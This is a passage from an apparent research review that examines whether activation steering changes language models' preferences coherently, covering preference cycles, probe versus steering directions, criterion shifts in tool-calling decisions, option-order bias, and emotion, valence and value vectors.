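Near-total control over single pairs can produce choices that no ranking fits. Take three tasks, x, y and z. An experimenter pushes x up and y down in the first comparison, y up and z down in the second, and z up and x down in the third. If each push succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the probability of a cycle is

0.99³ + 0.01³ = 0.97

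This figure is inferred from the reported choice rate; Gilg and colleagues did not run the three comparisons as a set. It uses the cycle formula from the worked example, which *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) also uses to measure preference coherence. With the average rate of 0.95 across personas, the result would be 0.86.

No single set of utilities could produce the three rates. They violate weak stochastic transitivity because x beats y and y beats z 99% of the time, but x beats z only 1% of the time.

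The cycle would not show that steering had made the model incoherent, because the experimenter pushed x up when comparing it with y and down when comparing it with z. The three answers in effect come from three differently modified models, each of which might have a coherent ranking of its own. The example shows only that success on separately steered pairs is compatible with any pattern of choices, including a circular one, so such success is not evidence that the vector changes a utility function.

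A proper test would steer the same task, x, in every comparison that includes it. Steering only the tokens of x leaves comparisons between other tasks unchanged by construction. The test would then check whether one new utility for x fits all its new win rates. The invented figures below show two possible outcomes for x against rivals with utilities of 0, 1 and 2, where each utility difference has a variance of 1.

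| Utility of rival | Win rate if x moves to 1.5 | Win rate if x always wins 90% | Utility of x implied by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 2.28 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 3.28 |

In the first outcome, a single utility for x describes all three win rates. In the second, the push makes x win 90% of the time against every rival, so each comparison implies a different utility for x. Counting cycles would not reveal the problem, because x beats every rival. A test of strong stochastic transitivity would. x beats the best rival 90% of the time and the best rival beats the worst 98% of the time, so transitivity requires x to beat the worst at least 98% of the time, but it does so only 90% of the time. As in the earlier examples, unequal variances could hide even this failure.

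The published results cannot distinguish these outcomes. At a strength of 0.06, the rates are close to 0.99 for every type of pair, too high to show whether more strongly preferred alternatives are harder to beat. Rates at lower strengths, broken down by the original gap in utility, would be more informative. An experimenter could also keep the two-sided push but give each task a fixed strength, positive or negative, whenever it appears, so that the design could not create a cycle by itself. Steering every token changes every comparison, so that method would need a complete refit.

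If steering a task's tokens changed how much the model values the task, the model should also rate the task higher when rating it alone. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* found that steering the task's tokens had no noticeable effect on such ratings, while steering the token that opens the model's turn raised them in two of three response formats. The lack of effect from steering the task's tokens is weak evidence against a change in value, because these tests used the earlier vector, which also had only a modest effect on choices. Repeating the tests with the layer-23 vector would be an easy way to check this.

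Gilg and colleagues did refit utilities when a prompt, rather than a vector, changed the persona. With activation steering, they measured choice rates only.

### Removing the direction

Gemma's choices don't seem to depend on this one direction, since removing it rarely changed them. Gilg and colleagues deleted the component of every token's activation that lay along the vector and asked for the choices again. For each pair, they took the most common answer from three samples, which matched the unsteered answer 98% to 99% of the time at every layer they tested, including layer 23.

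Adding the vector can therefore determine a choice even though the model hardly needs the direction to choose. Gilg and colleagues favour the explanation that the computation is spread over many directions, so removing one has little effect. In support of this, they removed the direction and trained a second probe on what was left, which predicted the utilities of held-out tasks almost as well as the first. The second probe failed to generalise to new topics, but it tracked utilities under other personas nearly as well, with a median correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.58 for the original.

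This is partly good for a ranking. If the original preferences depend on other directions, moderate steering might leave them in place and add a term to them, as the orderly shift in the worked example assumes. But this also means that the vector is not the model's utility scale, and that the added term need not behave like a utility.

The control results are harder to interpret. Removing a random direction left only 75% to 96% of choices unchanged, a larger effect than removing the preference vector had. In a residual stream as wide as Gemma's, removing a random direction typically changes an activation by only about 1.4% of its length, yet adding random vectors more than four times that long had no effect in the steering experiment. One difference is that the removal applied to all tokens and the steering only to the tasks.

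Another possible reason is that the two controls measure different things. The steering control measures whether the model chooses the steered task more often on average. A random vector could reverse many individual choices in both directions and leave that average unchanged. If so, the control shows that the preference vector pushes choices in a particular direction, but not that a random vector of the same size preserves the ranking. Comparing each choice with its unsteered counterpart, as in the removal experiment, would show whether it does.

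*Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of evidence for good and bad states in language models, mentions the removal result and the failure on a larger model, but still regards the steering results as positive evidence that, at least at the moment of choice, a model compares unlike options on a single internal scale (a "common currency"). Steering the same task against many rivals would test this directly. If the model values options on one scale, the steered task should have the same new position in every comparison.

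### Better prediction, weaker control

The probe made better predictions on Qwen-3.5-122B (r = 0.943) but did not give better control, so Gilg and colleagues checked whether the steering strength was too low. At layer 38, they raised it from 0.1 to 2.0, which is 40 times the top of their first range (0.05). At 2.0, the added vector was twice as long as a typical activation. The swing in choices stayed between 0.05 and 0.17, with no steady increase. On average, the choices moved only slightly in the expected direction.

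Qwen-3.5-122B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks. Gilg and colleagues cite other work in which steering along a single direction was weaker in such models, but they draw no firm conclusion from a small pilot on one model. They may also have used the wrong vector, or a method of applying it that doesn't suit this model.

A good probe can be a poor steering vector because, to predict well, it has to cancel out variation unrelated to what it measures. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is a task's utility u plus unrelated variation n, and the second is 0.1n. The probe that subtracts ten times the second number from the first recovers u perfectly. But utility affects only the first number, and a vector of length one along the probe direction moves that number by just 0.1. Almost all of the vector's length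 goes into the second number, so if later layers base the choice on the first, most of the steering doesn't affect the choice.

Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for detecting a concept differed from the best direction for steering it in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Their three models included a smaller Gemma and a smaller Qwen, so this difference alone does not explain why one family responded to its preference probe and the other did not. More strength should also partly compensate for a poorly angled direction, but a 40-fold increase made no clear difference on the large Qwen model.

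Probes that predict well have failed to give control in other settings too. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a failed attempt to correct medical reasoning errors with 29 steering configurations. The probe's confidence on a question was uncorrelated with the effect of steering on that question (r = −0.002). The paper attributes the failure to overlap, estimating that 88% of the steering vector's signal was shared with the computation the model needed for the task. Similar overlap would be a serious problem for preferences, since a vector that also carried information about what a task involves could distort comparisons it was not meant to affect.

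*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 pairs of concepts and found that steering worked better when a concept was readable through the model's own output layer. Continents scored 0.70 on this measure, and steering raised the probability of the target answer by up to 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Concepts related to odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01. The measure suits vectors that act directly on the next word, but it may be less informative for a vector placed on the description of a task, whose effect has to pass through later tokens before it reaches the answer.

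Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to steer actions instead of task choices. The open model gpt-oss-20b moved through a small maze described in text and reasoned before each step. From the activations of up to 12 reasoning tokens, a non-linear probe predicted how settled the model was on one of the four possible moves, with a rank correlation of 0.771, compared with 0.644 for a baseline that used only the length of the reasoning. Adding a vector associated with a particular move made the model choose that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector of equal length.

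The probe predicted how decided the model was, whereas the steering was meant to change which move it chose, so the contrast between their results is less stark than it first appears. The activations at that point could contain information about how decided the model is without representing its choice of move in a form that a single vector can alter. Replacing all 12 activations with those from another decision made the model choose the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases, so the location does have some influence on the choice. Okcu and colleagues also had no vector known to work on this model, which they could have used to confirm that their method could succeed.

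Changing the written reasoning was far more effective. Okcu and colleagues added one sentence asserting that the model's second-favourite move was correct. The model always switched to that move when it had given its eventual action a probability below 0.7, and it switched in 62.5% of cases when the probability was at least 0.95. Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. The same vector might therefore affect a model that reasons first differently from one that answers immediately, because the reasoning can also influence the choice. Gemma named its task at the start of the reply, so its results do not show how steering affects a model that reasons first.

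## Steering that changes decisiveness or favours a fixed answer

Steering can change a model's answers without changing how it ranks the options. It can make every preference stronger or weaker, or make the model favour one answer whatever the options are. Two experiments come close to measuring these effects. One steered decisions about whether to act, and the other steered the order of words in phrases such as "men and women".

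### Sensitivity and criterion

Psychologists developed signal detection theory to study people who must say whether a faint signal is present. A listener who says "yes" more readily catches more signals but also raises more false alarms, so the share of signals caught is a poor measure of hearing. The theory therefore measures both sensitivity (d′), which is how well the listener tells signals from noise, and the criterion (c), which is how much evidence the listener needs before saying "yes".

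*Sensitivity or Criterion?* applies this theory to language models that must decide whether to act, for example by calling a software tool. A hit is acting when the situation warrants it, and a false alarm is acting when it does not. With a hit rate of H and a false-alarm rate of F,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

where z is the inverse of the function Φ in the Thurstonian formula. A positive c means that the model is reluctant to act.

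Qwen3-8B, for instance, called a tool in 81% of the test cases that needed one and about 30% of those that did not. The z values of these rates are 0.89 and −0.53, so d′ is 1.42 and c is −0.18. A more reluctant model with the same d′ but a c of 0.5 would have rates of 58% and 11%. It would miss many more of the cases that needed a tool, although it could tell the two kinds of case apart equally well.

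### How far steering moved the criterion

The steering vector came from 1,880 yes-or-no questions about physical situations, such as whether a humidifier is a wise choice for a very dry room. For each model, the researchers trained a probe to predict the model's own answers, whether or not they were correct, from its activation at the last token, 60% of the way through its layers. They added the probe's direction while the model worked on 600 examples from When2Call, a benchmark that offers four replies, one of which is a tool call. Half of the examples required a tool call.

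They tried a grid of positive and negative strengths and treated a strength as stable if d′ stayed within 25% of its unsteered value. They then selected the stable strength with the lowest c. The table gives the results for the five main models. Its last column is an estimate calculated from the published criteria, call rates and changes in accuracy.

| Model | Selected strength | c before | c after | Tool calls | d′ kept (estimate) |
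|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16 | −0.18 | −0.32 | 56% to 60% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96 | +0.10 | +0.01 | 47% to 50% | about 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64 | +0.78 | +0.59 | 24% to 29% | about 90% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 64 | +0.39 | −0.13 | 37% to 55% | 75–80% |
| phi-4 | 32 | −0.30 | −0.33 | 57% to 59% | about 85% |

Strengths are in the unit described earlier, the mean activation length divided by √d. Qwen3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions (√d = 64), so a strength of 16 means a steering vector a quarter as long as a typical activation. That is about four times the strength at which Gilg and colleagues achieved near-total control of Gemma's task choices, which was 0.06 of the typical activation length.

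Only Mistral's criterion moved far, and Mistral also came closest to the 25% limit on lost sensitivity (d′). The shift in Qwen3.5-27B was no larger than the shift from random vectors of the same length. The small shift in phi-4 disappeared when the researchers chose the strength on half of the examples and measured the effect on the other half. In Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the cleanest cases, steering moved the criterion by 0.14 and 0.19 and reduced d′ by roughly 7% and 10%, so its effect was mostly, but not purely, on the criterion.

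Of the 16 models, 11 moved significantly towards acting. Only four of them had a shift that was at least three times as large as under the control vectors, steady as steering strength rose, and largely intact after the researchers removed directions linked to refusal, sycophancy and engagement. Three of these four are in the table, and the fourth is Command-R.

One model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, had no usable steering strength, because none kept d′ within the limit. This may be partly because steered runs allowed at most eight new tokens, and this model is built to reason before it answers.

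A steering vector may have a usable strength on one task but not on another. For Mistral, the same vector had stable strengths on When2Call and on two of four other benchmarks, but not on the remaining two. A preference study would therefore have to find the stable range on its own comparisons.

### A readiness to act or a favourite word

A low c can mean that a model is ready to act, or just that it favours the word "yes". To separate the two, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* also asks questions in reverse, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. A model reluctant to act should answer "yes" to these more often, while one that favours the word "no" should keep answering "no". Of the 16 unsteered models in this test, GLM-4-32B and three Qwen3.5 models mostly answered "no" to both versions, so their apparent caution was a bias towards the word "no".

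The researchers ran the same check on four models that they had trained to imitate steered copies of themselves. Qwen3-8B's rate of acting rose by 30 percentage points under the original wording but fell by 11 under the reversed wording. Half the sum of these changes, about 9 points, is the change in readiness to act. Half the difference, about 20 points, is the change in preference for "yes". The change in preference for "yes" was the larger of the two in all four models.

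The researchers also tried adding a constant to the score of one answer token instead of steering, choosing the constant's size from 50 labelled examples. This matched or beat steering in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Such a constant is the label bias in the worked example, so a steering vector can appear to change a model's disposition while doing little more than favouring one token.

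Stronger steering can turn a lean towards one answer into a fixed answer. In Gemma-3-12B, doubling the strength from 2 to 4 raised the share of "yes" answers from 47% to 81%. Random vectors could also produce a fixed answer. The researchers scaled up two random vectors for each of four models, aiming to disturb the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores as much as the chosen vector did. Four of the eight made the model give the same answer almost every time, "no" in three cases and "yes" in one. Bigelow and colleagues' averages could not distinguish a fixed answer from random answering under very strong steering, but these results show that fixed answers do occur.

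Steering does not always bias a model towards "yes", however. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports a test of a Qwen and a Llama model on 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions. Each model answered each question 750 times, once for every combination of ten concept vectors, 15 layers and five steering strengths. Among questions that the models normally answered "no", each model said "yes" noticeably more often on only one. Qwen claimed a special interest in fruits 22.7% of the time, and Llama said that snakes have eyelids 11.2% of the time.

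The same data also show a shift toward "no". On one question that both models normally answered "yes", steering reduced "yes" answers to 51.5% in Qwen and 30.1% in Llama. A check that uses only questions whose answer is "no" would miss this shift.

BBQ, a test of social bias, lets the model answer "unknown". According to *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026), a bias score under steering therefore mixes which group the model picks with how often it picks one at all. A preference test that excludes refusals would have the same problem.

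### Applying the split to forced choices

Questions about whether to act have right answers and preferences do not, so using d′ and c for forced choices is an extrapolation. Let H be the rate at which the model answers "A" when the option with the higher utility carries that label, and F the rate when the lower one does. For a pair with a utility gap of g and a label bias of b, H is Φ(b + g) and F is Φ(b − g), which gives

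d′ = 2g and c = −b

So d′ follows the gap and c follows the bias, the same separation that the worked example achieved by keeping the two orders apart.

The 25% tolerance is loose enough that a steering strength could pass the test for stable d′ and still more than double the number of cycles. In the worked example, shrinking every gap by a quarter lowers the rate for neighbouring options from 0.84 to 0.77 and raises the cycle rate from 4.1% to 8.8%.

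Computing d′ also requires knowing which option has the higher utility. An experimenter who took this from the unsteered ranking would mistake an orderly rise of one option above others for lost sensitivity, so they would need to refit the ranking at every steering strength. Even then, the overall d′ could stay constant while comparisons with the steered option became more decisive and the others became less decisive.

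### Weakening and strengthening existing preferences

English speakers usually say "men and women", although "women and men" is just as grammatical. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models*, collected 75 such pairs in each of eight languages: English, German, Russian, Indonesian, Arabic, Turkish, Japanese and Chinese. They compared the probabilities that six open models gave to the two orders with the frequencies of those orders in web text. On average across languages, the models favoured the more common order in 73% to 79% of cases, but they matched how strongly people prefer that order less well, with probabilities off by 0.19 to 0.24.

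Yang and colleagues steered one of these models, Qwen3-4B, at layer 14, using a unit vector scaled by 10, 20 or 50 in both directions. The vector came from a probe that predicts how strongly usage favours one order over the other, regardless of which is more common. Strong positive steering made the orders that the model had favoured less likely and the others more likely. The effect was clearest in Indonesian and Russian and milder in English. It was hard to see in Japanese and Chinese, where many probabilities started close to zero or one. Yang and colleagues plot these effects as curves but do not estimate their average size.

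"Men and women" is a useful example because the model's preferred order differs between languages. At strengths of −10 and −20, steering made "men and women" less likely where the model had strongly favoured it, and made "women and men" less likely in Turkish, where the model had favoured that order. The vector therefore did not impose one order, as expected, because the probe had learned the strength of a preference and not its direction.

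The signs of the effects are harder to explain. Positive steering should have made preferences more lopsided, but it flattened them, and negative steering weakened them in the "men and women" example. If both directions weaken preferences, the vector is more likely to be a general disturbance, like the decay factor in Xu and colleagues' formula, than a way to control decisiveness. Testing a random vector of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

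If steering only flattened the choice probabilities, every majority choice would stay the same, as it does at a higher sampling temperature. But the experiment cannot test whether the preferences still form a consistent ranking, because each phrase has only two orders and a cycle requires at least three options.

Steering can also strengthen a model's existing preference. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a vector from the difference between correct and incorrect answers and added it to the version of Gemma-3-4B without chat training. On questions about social bias and safety, the vector favoured whichever answer the model already gave a higher probability, even when that answer was wrong.

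A steering vector that widened the gaps between utilities would make preferences look more coherent. In the worked example, doubling every utility gap cuts the cycle rate from 4.1% to about 0.05% without changing the ranking. A fall in cycles under steering may therefore mean only that the model expresses the same preferences more decisively.

In a third pattern, steering pushes all items towards one answer and blurs the differences between them. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) tested sentences with an implied meaning, such as those where "some" is taken to mean "not all". A vector of fixed strength made four models adopt the implied reading more often, but the sentences' scores under steering had no significant correlation with their scores before it. Weak correlations don't prove that the original order had vanished, though pure flattening would have preserved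 it.

### The dispute over option order

Fixed answers were a problem for preference tests before anyone added steering. After *Utility Engineering* appeared, critics pointed out that in several comparisons the order of the options influenced the answer more than the options themselves. They argued that the measured preferences were weak at best and at worst outweighed by simple habits. A defender replied that order is one of many sources of variance in a Thurstonian model and needs no special treatment. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted always answering "A" as indifference.

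How strongly models favour one position varies widely. In *PerSo* (2026), 15 models chose between two persuaders shown in random order. Twelve picked the first 45% to 58% of the time, and the other three picked the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines 27 runs, in which models chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time.

Averaging over both orders preserves the majority choice if the bias adds the same amount to whichever option comes first. Yu and colleagues prove that under this kind of assumption the average scores keep the options in their original order. If option x instead gains p when it comes first, and option y gains q, the average log-odds of x over y are the true difference plus (p − q)/2. As with the offsets in the log-odds model, gains that are constant for each option but differ between options distort the ranking,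 and gains that depend on the opponent can leave a cycle after averaging.

Even a constant bias makes preferences harder to detect. In the worked example, with each question asked ten times in each order, a label bias of 3 left neighbouring options tied in most tests. The preferred option would win the majority more than 99% of the time with a bias of 1, and 82% of the time with a bias of 2. If steering increased the bias, a number of repetitions that was ample at strength zero could become far too small.

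Unlike ordinary variance, the bias also shrinks small gaps proportionally more than large ones. With a bias of 2, a true gap of 1 appears as 0.20 in the averaged data and a true gap of 2 appears as 0.67, more than three times as large instead of twice. For three equally spaced options, a Thurstonian model can match these figures only by giving the middle option extra variance, even though the distortion comes from the label. The defence therefore holds for which option the model prefers, but not for the strength of that preference.

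Averaging over both presentation orders can make a difference in order bias look like a difference in preference. Llama 3.1 70B compared product descriptions written by language models with ones written by people. It chose the model-written text 63% of the time when it had written that text itself, and about 83% of the time when another model had. Order bias explains most of this apparent dislike of its own writing. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found that order alone decided 72% of the comparisons with its own texts and 26% of the others. Averaging turns those comparisons into ties, which pulls the rate towards 50%. Among the comparisons that came out the same way in both orders, the two rates differed by only about two percentage points. A steering vector that increased order bias for some options more than others could create apparent changes in preference in the same way.

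In earlier tests cited in *GYROval* (2026), an option's label often affected the model's choice more than its position did. Neither warning the model that the order was random nor asking it to reason first removed the bias. For hosted models that return only text, *GYROval* treats reordering the options as the only workable correction.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offer evidence for a position between the two sides. They had twelve models choose between investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk, and the choices were transitive or very nearly so. The models did worst on two other tests, one that offered the same portfolio under both labels and one that added a third portfolio clearly worse than the first two. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of the models' preferences is fairly stable but their strength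 is not, and that this instability is visible only when a model is nearly indifferent between the options.

A steering study could easily check for a bias towards "A" by offering the model two identical options, because any lean must then come from the label or position. Repeating the check at every steering strength would show whether the bias grows. It would also help test whether "always A" reflects indifference between the options. If the bias adds a constant b to the log-odds of "A", the log-odds from the two orders of a pair sum to 2b, however far apart the options are in utility. If the model defaults to "A" only when it is indifferent, the sum should shrink as the gap in utility widens.

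## Emotion, valence and value vectors: effects on whole rankings

A vector meant to make a model more fearful or more benevolent may change its preferences among many options at once. Researchers usually check whether the vector changed the trait it was built for, but this doesn't show whether the model's other preferences are still consistent with one another. Studies of emotions, valence (how good or bad something seems) and human values give partial evidence on this.

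### Fear and the axioms of choice

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether emotions make a model's choices less consistent. They trained probes to tell emotional text from neutral text and used the probes to build steering vectors for emotions such as fear, anger and sadness. They added each vector to every token at layers 25 and 26 of Qwen3-4B, which reasoned before it answered. For comparison, they prompted the model to act out each emotion.

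The consistency test covers four axioms. Completeness requires that the model can compare any two options, and transitivity rules out cycles of preference. Continuity requires that if y lies between x and z in value, some gamble between x and z is exactly as good as y. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which one the model prefers. A chooser who satisfies all four acts as if maximising expected utility. The share of test decisions that satisfied the axioms fell modestly under both methods, and fell further with stronger steering.

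Tak and colleagues interpret the drop as a partial disruption of preference coherence. The drop need not mean more preference cycles, because the overall score pools the four axioms, and a chooser can violate independence while ranking every option without contradiction.

They also considered that an emotion might replace one utility function with another while choices stay consistent. They treated the steered model as approximately rational and fitted a utility of x^ρ to a gain of x dollars. Without steering, ρ was about 1. Fear lowered it, and with steering vectors it fell gradually as strength increased. If the model weights outcomes by their stated probabilities, a ρ of 1 makes a 50% chance of $100 worth $50 for certain. A ρ of 0.5 makes it worth only $25, because the square root of 25 is half the square root of 100. Both exponents describe a coherent chooser. However, it is also possible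 to fit an exponent to inconsistent choices, so the smooth change in ρ does not show that the utility model kept fitting well.

Prompting had a cruder effect. A model told to act afraid rejected every gamble that combined a possible gain with a possible loss, so its loss aversion could not be estimated. The same problem arises in a Thurstonian model when one option wins every comparison. With the fear vector, the model still accepted some gambles, but the fitted boundary between accepting and rejecting included a fixed "entry fee", an extra gain that the model required before it would risk any loss. Tak and colleagues interpret this fee as greater sensitivity to losses, but a bias towards answering "reject" would also produce it.

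A published sample of reasoning from the larger Qwen3-8B suggests another way to misread the results. The model had to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today. Under a fear vector at a strength of 100, within the range Tak and colleagues recommend for this model, the reasoning turned to which option was worse. If steering made a model consistently pick the worse option, its choices would form a reversed ranking with no cycles, and a utility model would fit them well.

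### Attaching a good or bad state to an option

If an emotion vector stays on while a model makes a choice, it can affect how the model reads the question as well as how it values the options. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, avoided this by switching the steering off before the choice. They built a valence vector from short passages about positive states, such as contentment and relief, and negative ones, such as dread and frustration. A model then "visited" two zones with meaningless labels, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each, and wrote about each visit. Berg and Kaiser steered the model only during its visits to one zone, then asked which zone it would like to continue in.

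More positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, partly because it made the descriptions more cheerful. To remove the influence of the wording, Berg and Kaiser had the model write all its descriptions without steering and then reprocess the finished text, adding the vector only while it processed the visits to one zone. The text was therefore identical in all conditions, and only the cache (the intermediate results that a model stores for text it has already processed) differed. The log-odds of choosing the steered zone still rose with the dose in five of the seven models tested.

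Berg and Kaiser also asked which zone the model would rather avoid. The effect reversed in every model that had shown it under the original question. This is good evidence that the vector changed how the model evaluated the zone, because a vector that only made the steered zone's name more likely would have done so under both questions. When they combined the two questions, in all seven models the valence vector had a larger effect than any of 24 random vectors.

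The new value seemed to be attached to the zone itself. In three models, steering passages about another person's visits moved the model's choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08. The model's predictions of what a third person who had visited neither zone would choose shifted at least as much as its own choice. A utility should behave this way, because it is attached to an option and should affect every comparison that includes that option.

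With only two zones, though, the experiment cannot test whether the values form a ranking. That would take at least three zones, for example steered at doses of −1, 0 and +1. Suppose the log-odds were 0.8 for the positive zone over the neutral one and 0.5 for the neutral zone over the negative one. If each zone had a single utility under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for the positive zone over the negative one would be their sum, 1.3. A clearly different value would mean that the effect of steering depends on which other zone is offered.

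Berg and Kaiser capped each model's steering strength at a level where it still wrote coherent text, so their results do not cover strengths at which the text breaks down. Even below the cap, Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-Small-24B became much worse at repeating the earlier descriptions as strength increased, so at high strengths these models may have been choosing between options they remembered poorly. Vectors for unrelated contrasts, such as indoor and outdoor, sometimes shifted the choice in the same direction whether Berg and Kaiser added or subtracted them, which suggests a general preference against steered options. In a larger set of options, this preference would lower the rank of every steered option, whatever the vector was supposed to represent.

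Gemma-3-27B was one of the two models without a robust effect under the original question, although Gilg and colleagues controlled its task choices almost completely with their probe-based preference vector. This contrast does not show that valence and preference are unrelated in Gemma, because the experiments used different layers and options and steered different text. Gilg and colleagues steered the task descriptions within the choice prompt, whereas Berg and Kaiser steered earlier passages about a zone.

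### An axis of approval and agreement

A direction that appears to represent value may also represent agreement. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B for its opinion of 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option". The model either chose between supporting and opposing each statement or rated its support from 0 to 9. At layer 28 of 48, the first principal component (the direction along which the model's activations varied most) accounted for 26% of the variance, and a statement's position along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's decision.

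Steering along this direction also changed how positively the model judged news headlines. The same direction separated true statements from false ones when the model judged whether one letter comes before another in the alphabet. Lu and colleagues therefore call it the valence-assent axis, a single dimension for "what is good" and "what is true".

Scores along this axis correlated at 0.995 with scores along an axis derived from the alphabet task, but this is weaker evidence for a single dimension than it seems, because the two directions themselves correlated at only 0.64. Fairly different directions can give nearly the same scores when most statements fall into two groups, such as true and false.

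Lu and colleagues tested 11 steering strengths: zero, five negative and five positive. For each layer, they took the widest range in which the model's average support moved in only one direction as strength increased, in both answer formats, and rescaled it to run from −1 to 1. This excludes any strength at which average support levels off or reverses, so the smooth response curves are partly a product of the design. "Extreme" steering here means the end of the selected range.

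Even within this range, the model's arguments got worse. When asked to evaluate 30 debatable claims, such as that aliens have visited Earth, the model moved steadily from opposing them to supporting them as steering strength increased. Its reasoning was factually correct and consistent with its conclusion in 66.7% of cases at −1, but in only 36.7% at +1. In tasks with known answers, the model often gave false arguments that fitted the false conclusion when it was steered against the truth. For example, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically by reasoning that "i" comes before "h". So an explanation that agrees with a steered choice is poor evidence that the choice reflects a stable preference.

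The effect on a ranking depends on how experimenters measure the ranking. If steering raises approval of every statement equally, forced choices between statements will stay the same, because they depend only on differences in utility. Ratings will rise, and some may become tied at the top of the scale. On a scale that ends at 9, for example, a push of four points would change ratings of 3, 5 and 7 to 7, 9 and 9. Such a push resembles the change in criterion described in the previous section more than a change in values. Pairing each statement with its opposite, like the reversed questions in that section, would help distinguish a change in criterion from a change in values.

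Lu and colleagues tested some comparisons that the vector was not expected to affect. It changed choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no significant average effect on 20 neutral pairs, such as "apple" and "banana". This is evidence against a general bias, but weaker evidence that a ranking would stay the same. The choice of which word in a neutral pair counts as positive is arbitrary, so a shift towards "apple" in one pair could cancel a shift away from "chair" in another. The average size of the changes, ignoring their direction, would be a better test.

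### A circle of human values

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) studied relations among many values using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges human values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as achievement and power, tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as independence and conformity, conflict. The circle has 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart, and the expected similarity of two values is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

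The researchers assembled about 26,000 examples, each with a question, an answer that expresses a particular value and an answer that is neutral about it. They used 200 examples per value to build steering vectors with seven methods. Four derive a direction from the difference between the activations for the two answers. These include difference of means and sparse activation steering, a variant that first breaks the activations into more specific features. The other three search for a vector that makes the desired answer more likely.

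To compare the vectors with the theory, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one and calculated the similarity of every pair. The table shows the rank correlation between these 190 similarities and those the circle predicts, for two versions of Qwen3.5-9B. The gain is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the base model chose the answer expressing the target value.

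| Source of the vectors | Match with circle, base model | Match, instruction-tuned model | Gain on target value, base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse activation steering | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| Other activation-based methods (two) | 0.27 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.21 | 9.4 to 9.7 |
| Methods optimised for the answer (three) | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.06 to 0.06 | 5.5 to 9.6 |
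| Activations without steering | 0.22 | 0.13 | None |

The activation-based vectors matched the circle better than the model's ordinary activations did. The optimised vectors barely matched it, even though two of the three optimised methods steered nearly as well as the activation-based ones. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, weakened the match for every method. This matters for preference experiments because they usually use instruction-tuned models.

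A correlation of 0.51 is moderate, and its reported p-value, below 10^−13, overstates the certainty because the 190 similarities come from only 20 vectors. Some of the correlation may also come from the data, because annotators often assigned several values to the same argument, and two values that share many arguments will tend to have similar vectors. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured examples with a single value, the correlation for sparse activation steering fell from 0.51 to 0.31, though about half of the examples in that test still had more than one value. But the correlation for unsteered activations also fell, and the gap between the two families of methods remained.

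### Effects on values that were not the target

Abootorabi and colleagues also steered towards each value in turn and measured the change in how often the model chose answers expressing each of the other 19. Some vectors are generally stronger than others, and some values are easier to raise, so the researchers subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average change. They then checked whether the remaining effects followed the circle.

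With the activation-based methods, the effect declined with distance round the circle. One measure scores how consistent this decline is, with 1 for a perfect decline. On the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the activation-based methods scored between 0.33 and 0.83, compared with 0.08 to 0.20 for the optimised methods. The gap was larger on Llama-3.1-8B, where the activation-based methods scored between 0.43 and 0.99 and the optimised methods scored below zero.

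Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that steering one value raises compatible values and suppresses opposing ones. But their adjusted scores subtract the average change across all values, so they show only how each value changed relative to that average. If a benevolence vector raised universalism (concern for all people) by eight points, power by four, and all values by six on average, the adjusted scores would be +2 for universalism and −2 for power. Power would appear suppressed even though it had risen.

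Differences in steering success complicate the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B. Three of the four activation-based methods raised the target value by 17.6 to 19.9 points, while the optimised methods raised it by only 6.0 to 7.5. A vector that barely changes its target value has little effect to transfer to other values. Across all 14 combinations of method and model, one measure of transfer had a correlation of 0.84 with the match with the circle and 0.78 with success on the target value. With so few cases, that difference is too small to show which matters more. ODESteer, an activation-based method, is one case in favour of the circle, because it gained only 6.6 points on Llama but its vectors still had a correlation of 0.31 with the circle.

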